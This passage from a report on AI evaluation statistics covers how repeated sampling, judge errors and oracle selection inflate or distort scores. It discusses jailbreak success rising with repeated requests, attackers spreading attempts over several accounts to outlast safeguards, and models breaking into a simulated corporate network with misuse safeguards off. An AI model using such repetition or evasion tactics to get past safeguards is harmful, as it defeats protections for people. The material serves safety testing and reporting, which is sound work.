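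Nguyen and colleagues measured the combined effect of repetition and judging. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, in their original wording and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They generated 100 responses to each request and applied three automatic judges:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
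- A classifier trained on human preferences scores one response per request, which a separate model picks as the most promising.
- The language model Qwen3-30B follows written instructions that give a refusal zero and score other responses by how specific and convincing they are.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
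| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | – | about 42% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the responses were incoherent. The strictest judge came much closer to the human review, which was one person's opinion. If the review was right and Qwen3-30B missed nothing, only about one false alarm per 700 harmless responses would explain the four extra requests it counted.

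Even the lowest figure supports the safety concern behind the experiment. The model appeared to refuse or fail every request when asked once, but gave a harmful answer to roughly two in five when each was asked 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training made harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. The experiment tested three small models, so it can't establish how well current commercial systems resist repetition.

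Judges can disagree about how attacks rank as well as about the level of risk. In the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one of eight attack methods ranked first under keyword matching, with an ASR of 96.0%, and last under Qwen3-30B, with 2.7%. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the method's selected responses from one model, they found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it. Those 31 contained no refusal but were of no use to an attacker.

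A judge can favour one model over another even if it is equally accurate on both. For single responses, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

tα + f(1 − α)

where α is the true share of harmful responses and t is the share of those that the judge detects. In their example, two models each give harmful responses half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. The figures they give imply the following error rates:

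| | Harmful responses detected | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe, but only the judge's errors differ. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case where changing the judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36%. An evaluator can correct for such errors by having people label a sample of each model's responses and estimating t and f separately for each model.

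### Attempts in developers' and testers' reports

A single refusal rate doesn't measure how much the risk grows when someone repeats a request. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. If every request has the same 8.5% chance of getting through on each attempt, 59% of requests would get through at least once in ten attempts. If Astra always complies with the same 8.5% of requests and always refuses the rest, the figure would stay at 8.5%. Results for one, ten and 100 attempts would show which case is closer to the truth.

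A refusal rate also depends on which jailbreaks are in the test. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which can show whether old weaknesses have returned. It also uses automated attackers to look for new jailbreaks, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

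Safeguards can limit the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success. OpenAI has worked on safeguards that consider context across conversations, and its models refuse more when an account seems risky. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds before losing the account about 17% of the time. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%. An evaluation that allows 100 attempts with no risk of closure would overstate the risk from an attacker with one account and could understate the risk from an attacker with many.

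Reports on dangerous capabilities can mix average success rates with counts of tasks solved at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gives an average success rate of 59% on a set of complete attack scenarios. On a set of smaller tasks, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 (91%) at least once. Part of the difference may come from how success was counted rather than from the difficulty of the tasks.

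### When every run succeeds

The choice of measure matters least when a model always succeeds or always fails. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had planted no route into the network, so the models had to find their own. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the goal was to recover a particular administrator credential. The evaluators could therefore check success easily, without a judge's opinion.

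GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The observed success rate of a single run, the chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time are all 100% for both Astra models and 0% for Sol.

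The measures can differ widely. For example, AISI reported that in an earlier test, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a smaller and weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Model and test | One run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

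These are the unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k from the recorded runs. A headline could truthfully report either that Mythos Preview broke into the network or that it usually failed to. Only one summary is possible for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reliability also changes the cost of an attack. Zorz gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for an Astra run. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would need more than three such runs on average for each success.

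Winning all 12 runs is reasonably consistent with any true success rate from about 78% to 100%, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would win 12 in a row about 5% of the time. Even a 78% success rate is very high for an attack on a hardened network.

More runs would narrow the range, but they can't correct a fault that all the runs share. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. No security team was watching or responding, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with these safeguards on. The 12 runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network under these conditions, but because they are all attempts at one task, they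 can't show what share of real company networks it could break into.

If the first failed attempt alerts an active security team, the attacker may not get another, so the single-run success rate matters more than the chance of at least one success in several attempts.

### What zero failures can rule out

The weighted scores for floods and other extreme events need some of those events to have happened. In a safety test, the harmful behaviour may not occur at all. If a model has a true failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

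p = 3/n

If a model produces no failures in n independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, often called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Samples without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
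| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower. But a test of 1,000 samples can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that would fail thousands of times in a few million uses.

Each sample must also use an input drawn independently from those the model will receive. If an evaluator draws 100 responses to each of ten requests, the 1,000 clean responses don't justify a bound of 0.3%, because n is only ten for weaknesses that depend on the request. Suppose that 5% of requests always get a harmful answer. Ten random requests would include none of these about 60% of the time, however many responses the evaluator drew.

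A judge that misses harmful outputs also weakens the bound. If it detects only half of them, a test that flags none of n samples gives a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a test that produced no bad outputs. A model that refused a request may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it. They call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability, and use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

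Evaluators can compute the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any responses. To estimate the probability of a behaviour that can take many forms, they have to sample many responses and count those that show it, which takes far more computation.

The forecast assumes a regular pattern at the top of the list. If P is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n the quantity

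−log(−log P)

rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test, fit the line and extend it. They base this on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a probability of at least 0.01%, or 10^−4, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%, or 10^−3. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −4 to −3. If the line is straight, each further factor of ten in rarity multiplies it by 0.75 again.

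| Number of requests | Typical highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% |

The developer learns that a million requests in deployment will probably include one that elicits the behaviour about one time in 20, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

Many very small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk, the highest probability, and the share of requests above a given threshold. They tested the forecasts on several Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 in the table means a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

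| Quantity | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for one request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(The last row is for tests of 1,000 requests.)

The new method is better than the baseline, but its errors are still large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Given the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

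In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether some request would produce the word more than half of the time. A key word is only a rough sign of useful instructions, so false alarms could distort these forecasts too.

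Using only ten values also makes the forecast sensitive to luck. In the example with 1,000 requests, if the top 0.1% had a probability of at least 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 requests would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The forecast also depends on how far the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues checked it on sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones extends the line by a factor of a million. The rule of three requires no assumption about the line's shape, but it gives only an upper limit on the risk.

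Both methods assume that future requests resemble the test requests. This may be reasonable for ordinary customers if the developer tests on recent traffic, though people also find new uses for a model. It is much less reasonable for attackers who change their requests after each refusal. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. An adaptive attacker searches for the rare dangerous request, and so could find it in far fewer than a million attempts even if the forecast is one such request in a million.

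## What an evaluation report should state about its samples

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, and so does an ordinary benchmark score. A score of 60% could be the average of ten runs, the best of ten runs, or the share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries. Readers often have no way to find out which it is.

### What published results disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest check of current practice, covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It looked for the settings needed to repeat each test, such as the temperature, length limit and prompt. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' records contained none.

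The results came from a community database, so whoever entered the data may have caused some of the gaps. But the main settings in this check don't include the number of runs, so even a complete record might omit the number of samples behind a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half of the time. Different numbers of samples could explain some of these conflicts, but readers can't check whether they do.

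Research papers have similar gaps. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely say how many runs a pass@1 score rests on.

Selection can also happen before anyone draws a sample. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of 198 randomly chosen cards for fine-tuned language models, 73% gave evaluation scores, but only three gave results for more than one training run. According to two cards in the study, the released model was the best of three.

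Releasing the best of three models is sensible, and the released model's score is accurate if the developer chose it using questions outside the reported test. Choosing it by its score on the reported test is oracle selection among models. If the three models are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the three scores will be 1.7 points too high on average. Choosing the best prompt or temperature on the test questions has the same effect.

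Some benchmarks fix the number of attempts, which makes entries comparable. ImageNet allowed five labels per picture, and Argoverse 2 and Waymo request six predicted paths per car. Even with a fixed number, an oracle score doesn't measure what a user gets when no oracle picks the best attempt.

A short note about which samples a score uses can help readers interpret it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks, in which an agent sometimes has to stop because its data are unsound. Each model ran each task three times and was ranked by its average score, but according to a note above the main table, the accuracy columns use only the first attempt. Readers can therefore work out that the top two models, which correctly refused to continue in 23% and 21% of the cases that called for it, differ by one decision out of 52.

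The other is *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks*, which labels its minimum-of-16 errors as oracle quantities and reports them beside the errors of a single sample. The models rank differently on the two measures. One version of the driving model was trained on 229 recordings of roadworks and accidents, and another on 14,891 recordings of general lorry driving.

| Training data | ADE, one sample | minADE, oracle best of 16 |
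|---|---|---|
| 229 targeted recordings | 1.165 m | 0.697 m |
| 14,891 general recordings | 1.287 m | 0.663 m |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column would prefer the model that does worse when it can give only one path. The paper also explains that its error margins cover the randomness of sampling, with the model and the test scenes held fixed. They don't include the uncertainty from using only 26 test scenes.

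### What guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary practices, for public comment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because one run can make an agent look much better or worse than it is. They use five runs per task themselves. They also want reports to include the variation between runs on each task, and to stop presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. Separately, they recommend stating whether an agent is meant to work with a person or alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may suit a user who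 checks its work, but not a company that wants to leave it unsupervised.

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's *New Report*, an overview from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its accuracy on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test contains only some of the possible questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy. NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which usually gives narrower margins but requires more assumptions.

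That model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on one question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Their results were more consistent from run to run on questions about small tables of data than on questions about whether an argument is valid. Retrying would therefore produce more new successes on the validity questions, but these would mean little, because each question has only two possible answers and a model that gives each of them once is certain to be right once.

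The most detailed official guidance on sampling is *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside testers. The network includes the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and six other countries. *Best Practice* recommends running several trials per question and documenting the number of trials, the temperature and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends checking automatic judges against human judgements, reporting uncertainty, and stating how the trials for each question were combined.

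To prevent the selection described above, evaluators should tune prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. They should also record the settings they rejected.

The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of trials. It lists pass@k, majority vote and the mean as ways to combine trials and warns that the choice affects what the score measures, but it doesn't mention that pass@k, unlike majority vote, needs an oracle. It also doesn't cover jailbreak tests or the problems specific to testing agents, where the number of attempts often matters most.

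European law is less specific. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires certain developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but hardly explains what that involves. They attribute the lack of detail to how quickly the methods change, since detailed rules would soon be out of date. The drawback is that developers largely decide for themselves what counts as an adequate test.

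The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means results carry over from the test to real conditions. An oracle score presented as evidence of what users will get should arguably fail that requirement, because users have no oracle. Results are hard to reproduce unless the report states the number of samples, but requiring reproducibility doesn't by itself determine how many an evaluator should draw.

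*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes a standard for software-engineering tools built on language models. Its minimum report includes the number of runs, how the evaluator sampled them, the rule for stopping, a confidence interval for each main result, and the number of tokens used. The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can bias a comparison. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models after each run, up to ten runs, and stops as soon as the model they favour has the higher average. Ignoring ties, that model will come out ahead 82% of the time.

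### One set of results, reported several ways

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten questions, ten times each, and counts the right answers. Each question has many possible answers, but the model's wrong answers to any one question are all the same.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

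These 100 answers support very different numbers, depending on the claim:

| Claim | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often a user's single answer is right | pass@1 | 48% |
| How often a system that votes among five answers is right | Success rate with a majority vote | 48% |
| How often five answers include a right one | pass@5, an oracle figure | 69% |
| How often the model is right five times in a row on one question | pass^5 | 27% |
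| How well the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty | Sample-based Brier score (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 0.84 |

For path forecasts, the first row becomes the error of the path the system returns, and the energy score could replace the Brier score in the last row.

The system with the vote needs its own row because it draws five answers for each question, so it costs about five times as much to run. Here the vote barely improves the score. It helps on question 5, where the right answer is the most common one, but hurts on question 6, where it isn't. A report that gave only pass@5 would suggest that drawing more answers makes the system much better.

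The Brier score is poor because the model repeats its mistakes. On seven of the ten questions, at least nine of the ten answers agree, but the shared answer is right on only three of those seven, so trusting answers because they agree would often be a mistake. If every wrong answer had been different from the others, the Brier score would have been 0.42, half as high.

If these were ten attacks instead of ten questions, the relevant figure would be the chance of success within the number of attempts that an attacker can make and test. That chance is 48% for one attempt, 69% for five and 80% for ten. The report would have to justify the number of attempts it chose.

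A short summary can be literally true and still give the wrong impression:

| Misleading summary | Full summary |
|---|---|
| The model can solve 80% of the questions. | At least one of ten answers was right on 80% of the questions. Picking it out would take an oracle. A single answer was right 48% of the time. |
| The model scored 60%. | The best of ten runs scored 60%. The average was 48%. |
| With five samples, accuracy rises to 69%. | With five samples and a majority vote, accuracy stays at 48%. An oracle would reach 69%. |

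(The counts don't determine the best run's score, but 60% is the most likely value.)

The standard error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. It is 3 percentage points for average accuracy on these ten questions, but 13 points for accuracy on all questions of this kind, because another ten questions might be much easier or harder. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. A report that gives "48% ± 3" should state which one the figure estimates, because readers who assume it is generalized accuracy will think it is far more precise than it is.

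### What to disclose

A report on sampled outputs should include:

- the number of samples per task, and whether the score is their average, their best or a count of tasks with any success
- who drew the samples and whether they were independent, since a team that submits a finished list can choose what goes on it
- the temperature, prompt and length limit, and which questions the evaluator used to choose them
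- the selector, if there is one, and what information it had
- the number of tasks attempted, including any that crashed or that the evaluator later removed
- the rule for deciding when to stop sampling
- how often the judge accepts wrong outputs and rejects right ones
- the cost per task, including failed attempts and the selector
- the margin of error, and whether it covers new tasks or only new runs on the same tasks

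Judge error is on the list because it affects some measures more than others. The model in the example gave 52 wrong answers. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, we would expect about one of the recorded successes to be false. If the single successes on questions 7 and 8 were both grading errors, pass@1 would fall only from 48% to 46%, but pass@10 would fall from 80% to 60%. An evaluator who reports pass@k should therefore have people check the tasks with only one or two successes.

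The human check also has errors. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that most researchers use one to five raters per item, and finds that this is often too few to capture real disagreement on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. When a judge scores outputs for harm, the report should therefore give the number of human raters and how often they agreed.

The most useful single addition is the number of successes on each task. From the row of ten counts above, anyone can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k from one to ten. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the file would contain 500 small numbers. The file can identify tasks by number without revealing the questions, so evaluators can publish it even for a private benchmark. The Princeton comment notes that NIST's draft already suggests considering results for individual questions. Checking a majority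 vote or a Brier score would also require the answers, or at least labels that show which answers match.

### Cost, headlines and old leaderboards

Repeated runs are expensive because they use so many tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, ten runs of a 500-task benchmark take about 2.1 billion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this cost is a real problem for university groups, including their own.

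Larger improvements take fewer than ten runs to detect. By their estimate, a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, a 5-point improvement takes two, and a 10-point improvement takes one. A team with a large improvement can therefore report a single run, as long as it states that it ran only one. If the claimed improvement is 1 point, the team needs more runs or a weaker claim.

Repeating the same tasks is also not always the best use of a budget. In the example, the evaluator paid for 100 answers, and the table shows roughly how else they could have spent the money if other questions vary as much as these ten.

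| Use of 100 answers | Standard error for similar questions |
|---|---|
| 10 questions, 10 answers each | 13 points |
| 50 questions, 2 answers each | 7 points |
| 100 questions, 1 answer each | 5 points |

If the claim is only about average accuracy on similar questions, adding new questions improves the estimate more than adding new runs. But one answer per question can't show how consistent the model is. When questions are plentiful, two answers per question are a good compromise, because they show how much success varies between questions and make the result only slightly less precise. Safety tests need many samples per request, because the claim may concern 100 attempts at the same request.

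Developers and journalists also want one number. For most capability claims it should be pass@1, because that is closest to what a user experiences. Peng and colleagues rank their models by the average over three attempts and also report pass@k and pass^k. A developer who sells a system that draws many answers and picks one can put that system's score in the headline, if the selector works without access to the correct answers and the report gives the cost next to the score.

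A ranking is harder to keep simple because many neighbouring models will be too close to separate. Hariri and colleagues propose declaring no winner when intervals overlap, but this rule is stricter than it looks. If two scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 5.9 points. A formula in the same paper gives a 95% probability that the higher-scoring model is better when the gap is only 3.5 points. A leaderboard would do better to give an interval for the difference between two models' scores on the same questions.

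A stronger reason for caution is that pedestrian models have been compared on the best of 20 samples since 2018, so a new paper that drops this score can't be compared with earlier ones. The easy solution, which the lorry paper shows, is to print the old score, label it as an oracle figure and put the single-sample error beside it. If the older models are still available, researchers can also score them again, as Shahroudi and colleagues did with the energy score. If neither a model nor its outputs survive, only the old score is left, and it is valid only for comparisons at the same number of samples.

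Evaluators also may not fill in a long disclosure list. Reuel and colleagues take most of the details in their cards from existing records because evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.
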